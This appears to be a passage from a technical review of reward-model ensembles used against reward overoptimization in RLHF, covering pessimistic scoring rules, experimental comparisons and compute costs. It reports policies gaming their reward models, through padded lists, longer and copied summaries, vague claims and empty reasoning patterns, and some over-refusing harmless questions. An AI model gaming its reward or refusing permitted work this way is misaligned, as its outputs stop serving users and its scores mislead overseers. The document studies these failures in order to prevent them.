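Coste and colleagues took WCO from mathematical optimization and UWO from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They justified both by the results of their experiments. The later derivation by Hahami and colleagues shows what each rule assumes and how the strength of an ensemble's pessimism relates to the KL coefficient.

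Their imagined adversary gives the ensemble's members weights q₁ to q_k that minimize

Σ q_i·R_i + τ·KL(q ‖ equal weights)

The best choice makes each q_i proportional to exp(−R_i/τ). This mirrors the formula for the KL-penalized policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. If C is the average of exp(−R_i/τ) over the members, then log(k·q_i) = −R_i/τ − log C, and the adversary's cost is

τ·KL = −Σ q_i·R_i − τ·log C

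Adding this to the weighted score cancels the sum and leaves the pessimistic reward, −τ·log C.

UWO follows from expanding this expression. Write each score as the mean m plus a deviation d_i. The factor exp(−m/τ) comes out of the average, and for small deviations

exp(−d_i/τ) ≈ 1 − d_i/τ + d_i²/(2τ²)

The deviations average to zero and their squares average to the variance s², so C is approximately exp(−m/τ)·(1 + s²/(2τ²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ gives

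−τ·log C ≈ m − s²/(2τ)

which is UWO with λ = 1/(2τ). The variance term vanishes as τ grows, and the weights move to the lowest score as τ shrinks, which is why the formula has the mean and WCO as its limits.

The approximation is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it omits higher-order terms, the first of which is the average cubed deviation divided by 6τ². That term is positive when one member scores a response far higher than the others do, which is the case an ensemble is meant to catch. UWO scored answer B in the earlier example below every member's score because it omits the higher-order terms.

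Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient β, which removes one setting and gives λ = 1/(2β). At β = 0.01, λ is 50, which is 100 times the Cambridge team's best value for best-of-n (0.5, corresponding to τ = 1). If five scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, UWO subtracts 0.125 points at λ = 0.5 and 12.5 points at λ = 50. The full formula avoids such extremes. With five members at τ = 0.01, its result is always within 0.016 points of the lowest score, so setting τ equal to a typical β amounts to using WCO.

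The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. For five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate's relative error is about 71%, so a large λ multiplies a very uncertain number. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, since the higher terms are even harder to estimate. They note that τ could be a separate multiple of β, and the Cambridge settings suggest a multiple of about 100.

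Their paper also shows that pessimism is a choice. If a developer averages over uncertainty about the reward, Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty gives a score of β·log of the average of exp(R_i/β), which is higher than the mean whenever the members disagree. This optimistic score is 4.4 for answer B at β = 1. WCO and UWO follow only if the developer assumes that training will push the policy toward the reward model's errors, as Gao and colleagues had observed.

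### Later tests against a tuned KL penalty

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly support the Cambridge team's finding that a pessimistic ensemble beats PPO with a single reward model and no penalty, but they do not show a consistent advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty. All of them come from papers that propose another method and include ensembles as a baseline, so the researchers had less reason to make the ensembles perform as well as possible.

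*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most informative comparison. Their method measures how much the sum of the absolute values of a model's activations falls across its final layer, and penalizes the policy when this drop differs from the supervised model's. They trained Llama3-8B policies with this method and, as baselines, with a KL penalty and with ensembles of five reward models. They tried five values of β from 0.0001 to 0.5, and three values of λ. They then asked GPT-4 to compare each baseline's responses with those from the energy-loss method. The table gives each baseline's win rate against that method, counting a tie as half a win.

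| Test prompts | PPO alone | PPO with KL penalty | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 15.5% | 26% | 22.5% | 33.5% | 25.5% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 16% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 24% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 22% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 39% | 36% |
| Reddit summaries | 23.5% | 30.5% | 34% | 31% | 42% |

Every ensemble did better than plain PPO on all four sets. Compared with the KL penalty, WCO did better on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm, UWO did much better on summaries, and both did much worse on harmlessness. This comparison is indirect, because two policies that do equally well against a third may not be equally good.

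A bias shared by all five reward models may explain the harmlessness result. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimized policies often refused harmless questions out of excessive caution. If the training comparisons favour cautious answers, all five models will probably favour them too. A KL penalty at least discourages the policy from refusing much more often than the supervised model did.

Another advantage of WCO is that, unlike the KL penalty, it has no coefficient to tune. On AlpacaFarm, the KL-penalized policy's share was 34.5% at the best coefficient, 0.01, but only 25.5% at 0.0001 and 28.5% at 0.5. For summaries, the best coefficient was 0.1. Without such a search, WCO still came out ahead on three of the four sets, though only by half a point on summaries.

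Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the gold-model test at a larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and judged it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Their ensembles had four members that differed only in random seed. Most of the baselines, which included WCO, UWO and a KL penalty, still overoptimized. UWO's responses grew almost to the maximum length, as plain PPO's did, while WCO's stayed shorter.

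This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The description of the ensemble baselines mentions no KL penalty, and the Cambridge ensembles had not completely stopped overoptimization without one either. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues report testing the combination that had worked best in Cambridge, a pessimistic ensemble with a small KL penalty.

Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare policies from different points in training with the initial model. Plain PPO beat the initial model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and in 46.8% after 158. Over the same period, WCO's win rate fell only from 53.2% to 51.8%, and that of their own method rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. WCO largely prevented the decline but left the policy barely better than the initial model.

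Their method also trains the reward model to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. When the policy writes a token that the reward model gives an extremely low probability, training assigns a very low value to the continuation. The method was motivated by a comparison of a proxy reward model with the gold model. The proxy picked the better of two responses 75.9% of the time when the policy had used only familiar tokens, and 58.1% of the time otherwise. An ensemble would catch these errors only if its members disagreed about the unfamiliar responses.

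The worst result for an ensemble comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes suppressing policy updates where the reward model is unreliable. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, UWO with three reward models had a win rate of about 6%, against 60% for the proposed method. Enlarging each reward model from 410 million to 1 billion parameters made no difference. A win rate this low looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what pessimism can do, and Coste and colleagues had found three members noticeably weaker than four. Still, it suggests that UWO is less robust to its settings than the Cambridge results implied. The same paper varied the KL coefficient and found the usual trade-off between staying close to the reference and improving.

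### How well disagreement predicts error

UWO assumes that members disagree most where their scores are least reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tests this kind of assumption directly, without training any policies. It compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two use ensembles similar to the Cambridge one, but their members share most of their parameters, so they take less compute. The third randomly switches off parts of a single model and records how much its scores change, and the fourth calculates a statistical error for the final scoring layer.

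Each method produces an interval around every score. A prediction counts as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The study wants many predictions that are confident and right, and few that are confident and wrong. If a is the overall accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all comparisons that are confidently right and confidently wrong, its ranking score is

CT/(a + 0.2·(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2·a)

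Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of comparisons, with 50% confidently right and 5% confidently wrong. Its score is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. Each confident error affects the score more than each confident correct answer because confident errors are rarer. Doubling the confident errors to 10% would lower the score to 0.32, while losing five percentage points of confident correct answers would lower it only to 0.40.

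No method performed best throughout, and the ranking changed with the training data, the model's size and, above all, the model used as the starting point. The methods that keep the underlying language model frozen did much better when that model had already learned to judge responses from about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

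*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from a better starting model. The Cambridge reward models also began as general-purpose language models, with only a short round of supervised fine-tuning before they were trained on preferences. Their disagreement was still a good enough measure of uncertainty to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The ETH study does not test whether better uncertainty estimates would also produce better policies. Its largest ensemble with separately trained adapters throughout the network is built on a 4-billion-parameter model.

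## Google's experiment: ensembles from separate pretraining runs

The five reward models in each Cambridge ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving had encountered this problem at DeepMind a year earlier, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model, giving each member a new random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons.

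The researchers first used an ensemble of reward models to decide which pairs of Reddit summaries to label. From every 16 random pairs, they picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model trained on these pairs was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

To find out why, they trained a separate model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They could then compare the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead.

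### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, tested this idea. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task.

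Google's researchers built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these reward models. Each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different pretraining run, while all members of a fine-tune ensemble come from the same one.

The first task was to summarize Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The second was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, using Anthropic's comparisons. The third was to summarize news articles, and the reward models scored each summary on whether the article supported it.

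Two models evaluated the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same data as the others, so it could share their errors. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. It compared each response with one from the supervised policy, eight times in each order, and the majority of these comparisons decided the winner. Because this took a lot of compute, Eisenstein and colleagues used this method only for the largest reward models. The win rates include no human ratings.

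### Agreement on familiar text, disagreement after optimization

The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest models predicted 71.4% of preferences between Reddit summaries on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences appeared once a model was used to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above average, and models from different runs scored it 1.68 points above. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model with different pretraining scored the summary. The loss was a fifth with the smallest models, so using larger models did not solve the problem.

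Reward models that do equally well on held-out data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data don't determine how a model will behave there. Researchers call this underspecification. Two of the largest reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run. RLHF increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

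Given this finding, Eisenstein and colleagues think Anthropic's test with two halves of its comparisons may have understated how far the policy was exploiting its reward model, because the preference models in that test came from base models with the same pretraining data.

### Giving the scores a common zero point

The Bradley–Terry loss allows an arbitrary constant in each model's scores, and this constant can change which response a pessimistic rule prefers. Suppose one reward model gives a good answer 1 point and mistakenly gives a bad answer 3, while a second model gives them 1 and 0. The minimum score is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, so the rule prefers the good answer. If the second model's scores for this prompt were all five points higher, they would be 6 and 5. The minimums would then be 1 and 3, and the rule would prefer the bad answer, although neither model's predictions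 about preferences had changed.

The median has the same weakness. A variance penalty has it too. If C_i is the constant in member i's scores for a prompt, the variance of R_i + C_i is

Var(R_i) + Var(C_i) + 2·Cov(R_i, C_i)

and the last term differs between responses. The mean is unaffected, because the constants raise or lower every response to a prompt by the same amount. This changes neither the winner in best-of-n nor the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

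With r⁺ and r⁻ as the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the corrected loss that Eisenstein and colleagues used for each pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η·(r⁺ + r⁻)²

with η = 0.01. For any given gap, the second term is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite, such as 1 and −1. The news task did not need this correction, because its reward models learned from labels on individual examples, which already fix the zero point.

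### Separate pretraining worked better

The table shows how often T5-XXL preferred a response chosen with 3-billion-parameter reward models to one from the supervised policy. The chosen response was the highest-scoring of 64 for Reddit and of 32 for the assistant.

| Scoring rule | Reddit, fine-tune ensemble | Reddit, pretrain ensemble | Assistant, fine-tune ensemble | Assistant, pretrain ensemble |
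|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum (WCO) | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on Reddit and 77.9% on the assistant task. On Reddit, averaging five fine-tuning seeds added 2 percentage points, and separate pretraining added another 2.7. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble significantly above single models on both tasks. Its ratings favored separate pretraining for Reddit summaries, but did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble on the assistant task.

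For RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues kept the KL penalty and trained a policy roughly to convergence at each of several coefficients. This shows how the penalty and the ensemble work together. The next table gives T5-XXL's scores on the assistant task when the ensemble's reward is the mean of its members' rewards.

| β | 220M: one model | 220M: fine-tune ensemble | 220M: pretrain ensemble | 3B: one model | 3B: fine-tune ensemble | 3B: pretrain ensemble |
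|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

At β = 0.3 the ensembles made almost no difference, because the penalty kept every policy close to the reference. The ensembles mattered more as the penalty weakened. With the smallest reward models and β = 0.025, the policy trained against a single reward model collapsed, while the one trained against the pretrain ensemble kept most of its gain.

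At their best KL coefficients, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 2.32 and the pretrain ensemble reached 2.65. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means the ensemble would win about 58% of comparisons. This is some of the best evidence that an ensemble helps even when the KL penalty is well tuned, although the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The ensembles again did better when PaLM 2 judged the outputs, but its judgements showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's scores, with win rates falling at large KL distances.

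On news summaries, the ensembles brought only small gains, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Most of the gain came without pessimism

With the largest reward models, the plain mean had the highest best-of-n win rate on both tasks and for both kinds of ensemble. Pessimism helped slightly with the smallest models on Reddit, where subtracting the standard deviation raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

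Under RLHF, the pessimistic rule still had no consistent advantage. For the largest models at β = 0.01 on the assistant task, subtracting the standard deviation raised the pretrain ensemble's score from 2.65 to 2.69 but lowered the fine-tune ensemble's from 2.56 to 2.48. For the smallest models at β = 0.025, where overoptimization was severe, the subtraction lowered the pretrain ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64. Eisenstein and colleagues tried only one strength of this penalty, so tuning it might have improved the results. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, had found a clear benefit from pessimism under PPO.

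Averaging reward models can help even without a penalty for disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close on average to the gold reward, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the gold reward. The paper then derives how quickly the mean of several reward models converges as the ensemble grows. However, averaging over training runs can only remove errors that vary between runs.

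*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also found little difference between rules for combining scores, in a small test that used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the minimum, 13 for an uncertainty penalty and nine for the best single reward model. Most problems had no correct answer among the 32 because the policy was weak, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from pessimism.

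### Five small models against one larger model

A developer with enough compute to train five reward models could instead train one larger model. The Google paper's appendix allows a rough comparison, because five 770-million-parameter models have about 3.9 billion parameters in total and the largest single model has 3 billion. The ensembles in this comparison use the mean, and each RLHF score is the method's highest at any reported β.

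| Test, judged by T5-XXL | Five 770M models, fine-tune ensemble | Five 770M models, pretrain ensemble | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, best-of-64 win rate | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant, best-of-32 win rate | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Reddit, RLHF score | 1.66 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant, RLHF score | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The fine-tune ensemble did worse than the larger model on every test, though the difference was sometimes small. A developer with only one pretrained model at each size would therefore have done better with the larger one. The pretrain ensemble roughly matched the larger model on three tests and clearly beat it in RLHF on Reddit summaries, but it had nearly 30% more parameters than the larger model and needed five pretraining runs.

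The appendix does not give the KL distance of each RLHF policy, so the ensemble's policy may have reached its higher Reddit score by moving further from the reference.

### Errors that all the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' outputs and found patterns that the ensembles did not prevent. They measured these patterns in policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models.

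On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After RLHF, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Labelers had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, but optimization greatly exaggerated both preferences. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

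The KL penalty was active in all these runs and did not prevent the changes either. If the reference policy wrote lists in 8% of its responses, raising that share to 50% would require a KL distance of only about 0.6 nats. With this run's coefficient of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.03 points, so the policy could gain from the change even if the reward model overrated lists only slightly.

Pessimism might have reduced some of these habits. Only three of the five policies trained against individual members reached a similar share of lists, so the other two members may have rewarded lists less. The paper does not report these measurements for a pessimistic rule.

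Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to how far the policy had moved. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but they often underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Optimization can lead a policy to produce responses on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Dai and colleagues give the same reason for seeking alternatives to ensembles.

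### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit applies to any calculation based only on the members' scores. Write member i's score for a response y as

r_i(y) = q(y) + e_i(y)

where q is the response's true quality and e_i is the member's error. Now add any function h(y) to the quality and subtract it from every member's error. All the scores stay the same, and so do their minimum and variance. Five reward models that correctly value lists and five that all overrate them by three points can therefore produce identical scores. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as new human labels, or a justified assumption about the errors.

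The proof leaves room for ensembles to reduce errors that the members do not share. Suppose e_i = c + u_i, where c is an error common to all k members and u_i is specific to one, and all these errors are independent with mean zero. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected variance across members = ((k−1)/k)·Var(u)

If both variances are 1, the mean score of five members has an error variance of 1.2, and their expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the common error rises to 4, the error variance of the mean rises to 4.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8 even though the ensemble is much less reliable.

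Searching for high scores makes the error that the models share more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the top-scoring of n responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average, where v is the error variance. If the shared error and each model's own error both have variance 1 and n = 64, the bound is 4.1 points for one model and 3.2 for five. An infinitely large ensemble would lower it only to 2.9.

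### Looking for reward models that fail differently

Advocates of ensembles responded by trying to make the members more diverse. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this without repeating pretraining. They froze one pretrained model and trained five sets of small add-on matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They also added a term to the training loss that pushed the matrices of different members to be linearly independent, so that the members could not all learn the same adjustment.

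Zhai and colleagues got a different result on pessimism from Google's. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy still clearly overoptimized when trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble, but subtracting a penalty based on the members' standard deviation removed the problem. However, their summarization test used labels from a gold reward model, so it could not include the habits of human labelers that all members might learn. More of the error may therefore have shown up as disagreement between members.

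Another approach is to build the ensemble from different companies' models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical preference data with identical settings. They then used the reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher, and the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely closed this gap, but both families still differed from Alibaba's Qwen.

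This supports Google's finding that pretraining is an important source of diversity, but it also shows a problem with treating disagreement as error. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and a Llama reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". A pessimistic ensemble of the two could give both answers low scores, although neither is a mistake.

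Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge pairs of responses and compared their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

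n/(1 + (n−1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation, so these three were worth about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Adding weaker models to the panel increased its independence more than its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open models, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, still below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. These were prompted judges rather than reward models trained on preferences, but the results suggest that developing models separately does not make their errors independent.

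Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against such a panel. Four models from different families estimated the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. This average is fairly pessimistic. If three models give a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the average corresponds to a probability of 31%, while the ordinary mean would be 75%. Even so, accuracy rose and then collapsed, as the policy learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the models accepted.

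In a separate run with a single judge, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 1% of the judge's prompts. Accuracy then declined only slightly over the same long training run.

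## What an ensemble would cost at frontier scale

Researchers who propose other defences often rule out ensembles because they need too much memory or computation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, call full ensembles infeasible for sufficiently large models because of the memory required. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call the computing overhead prohibitive. A rough estimate supports these objections for some ensembles and contradicts them for others, depending mainly on how large the reward models are relative to the policy and whether they write text before giving a score.

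### Counting operations

Running a language model on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N, since computing the gradients takes another 4N. Both figures exclude the operations used for attention, which increase with the length of the text.

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on RLHF training software, divides a PPO step into six calls to four models. The table adds up the operations per response token. The PPO and GRPO columns assume that every model is the size of the policy. The last column uses InstructGPT's sizes (a 175-billion-parameter policy with 6-billion-parameter reward and value models) and is in billions of operations.

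| Call | PPO | GRPO with a reference policy | PPO at InstructGPT's sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 2N | 2N | 350 |
| Reward model scores it | 2N | 2N | 12 |
| Reference policy gives its log-probabilities | 2N | 2N | 350 |
| Value network predicts the score | 2N | none | 12 |
| Policy trains | 6N | 6N | 1,050 |
| Value network trains | 6N | none | 36 |
| Total | 20N | 12N | 1,810 |
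| Four more reward models | 8N, or 40% | 8N, or 67% | 48, or 3% |

These calculations assume that the policy and the value network train once on each response. If they train on it four times, a PPO step takes 56N and the four extra reward models add only 14%.

OpenAI chose a small reward model partly to save compute, and that choice would also have kept the extra compute for an ensemble low. The true figure for InstructGPT is a little below 3%, because the calculation leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into its updates. Anthropic's largest preference models were as big as its largest policy, so the figure there would have been closer to 40%.

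The KL penalty also needs a reference policy and one forward pass through it per response, the same as one policy-sized reward model. That pass is 10% of the PPO step in the table and 17% of the GRPO step, so dropping the penalty would free enough compute for a second reward model. At InstructGPT's sizes, the reference pass takes 19% of the operations, about seven times as much as four extra reward models, so OpenAI adopted the defence that takes more operations.

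### Memory

*Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, counts at least four models in a PPO run, including the frozen reference. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB in 16-bit form, more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100. Four more reward models of that size would take another 560 GB, which is all the memory on seven H100s, with no room left for the responses.

The models being trained take far more memory than the frozen ones. A common setup with the Adam optimizer uses about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A 70-billion-parameter policy then takes 1,120 GB, and so does a value network of the same size. The reference policy and one reward model take 140 GB each. The total is 2,520 GB for PPO and 1,400 GB for GRPO, which has no value network. Four extra reward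 models would add 22% to the PPO total and 40% to the GRPO total. If the extra models had 6 billion parameters each, all four would take 48 GB and fit on one GPU.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token but must keep all of them in memory. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for training such a model, with 106 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active. Four more reward models of this design would take 848 GB of memory, although each would do only as much arithmetic as a 12-billion-parameter model. For its RLHF stage, the recipe lists eight machines plus one for the reward model. If each additional reward model needed its own machine, a five-member ensemble would raise the total from nine machines to 13, an increase of 44%.

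A developer can avoid some of this by loading frozen reward models one after another, which trades memory for transfer time.

### Why extra scoring takes less time than the sums suggest

Operation counts don't predict running time well. Generating the response accounts for a tenth of the operations in the PPO column but takes most of the time in most measured runs. The policy generates one token at a time, and at each step the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, even if few responses are still unfinished. A reward model that outputs only a number can process all the tokens of a finished response at once.

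*RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured generation at more than 68.4% of RLHF time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found between 64% and 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, and the share rose with the maximum response length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a round figure of 60% for a 70-billion-parameter chat model with answers of at most 512 tokens.

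Reasoning models spend even more of their time on generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%.

Generation does not always take up most of the training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in a short first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37% of the time for one model and 23% for another. In the second stage, with longer reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. These runs used verifiable rewards, which took about 11 seconds to compute over the first stage's 150 steps. A developer who switches from a learned reward to a verifiable one therefore saves almost all of the time spent on scoring.

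The earlier operation counts can be converted to time by assuming that, outside generation, time is proportional to operations. If generation takes 70% of the time in a PPO step, the other 18N operations take 30%, and an extra 8N would lengthen the step by 8/18 of that 30%, or about 13%.

| Share of time spent on generation | Time added to PPO by four reward models | Time added to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
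| 70% | 13% | 24% |
| 90% | 4% | 8% |

This assumes that the extra models run one after another on the same GPUs. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured such an ensemble with four members of about 1.1 billion parameters each. It took 4.04 times as long as a single model to score a batch, and four hours to train instead of one.

Extra reward models could score finished responses while others are still being generated, if there is memory to hold the models. This would reduce the added time. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the GPUs spent between 46% and 82% of generation time waiting for a single unfinished response. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, average throughput per GPU fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second early in generation to 0.11 trillion near the end.

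*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that scores responses as they finish. It also reports that once the system had made generation more efficient, scoring took up a larger share of the remaining time. The more efficiently a developer's software already uses its GPUs, the less scoring it can do without lengthening training.

### Judges that write before they score

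An ensemble takes much longer to run when its reward models write out their reasoning. A generative judge of this kind takes about as long as the policy's own generation if it is the same size as the policy and writes as much text. If generation takes 70% of a training step, four extra judges on the same GPUs would add 280% to the step's time, making it almost four times as long.

Short verdicts from a small judge take much less time. Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Generation took 71% of the time, the judge 7% and training 22%. Running four more such judges in sequence would add 28% to the total time, about twice the increase estimated from operation counts for models half the policy's size.

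Detailed grading can take longer than generation. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes using a language model to grade every response against a list of criteria. With 64 prompts, eight responses to each and an average of 11.5 criteria, a training step needs 5,888 calls to the grader. Grading took about 60 seconds, generation 40 and the policy update 15. An ensemble of five such graders, run in sequence, would lengthen the step from 115 seconds to 355. A more efficient grader took 18 seconds, and with five of those the step would take 145 seconds.

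Developers can reduce this delay by grading some responses while the policy writes others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains models to write critiques, adds a scoring scheme to each training step. Scoring in sequence with generation lengthened the step by 85% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 33% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Running the two in parallel cut the increases to 26% and 17%, but developers still have to pay for the hardware that does the extra computation.

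Researchers accept delays of this size when the result improves. In *RRC* (2026), a scheme that ranks responses with a generative reward model raised training time by 26%, from 10.5 to 13.2 hours. The policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, rose from 35.8% to 38.7%.

### The cost of separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles from separately pretrained models, which require far more compute than fine-tuning several reward models from one pretrained model. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Four more runs would take 2.5 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning one of these models into a reward model on a million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/15,000 of the compute used to pretrain it.

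No plausible gain from an ensemble would justify four extra pretraining runs at the policy's full size. Small reward models again make an ensemble more practical, though they help less here than they did with scoring. Pretraining four more 6-billion-parameter models on as much text as a 175-billion-parameter policy would take 24/175, or about 14%, of the policy's pretraining compute.

A developer could instead avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from other companies' open models, but Christian and colleagues found that reward models built this way can differ in values as well as in errors. In Google's comparison at roughly equal total size, one larger reward model did better than five smaller ones that had not been pretrained separately.

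### Tuning and upkeep

Engineers also have to spend time on an ensemble. Before taking a minimum or a variance, they have to give the members' scores a common zero point. They also need to compare the spread of each member's scores, because a member with unusually large gaps between good and bad responses will dominate both calculations. Finally, they have to choose how many members to use and, for UWO, how heavily to penalize disagreement.

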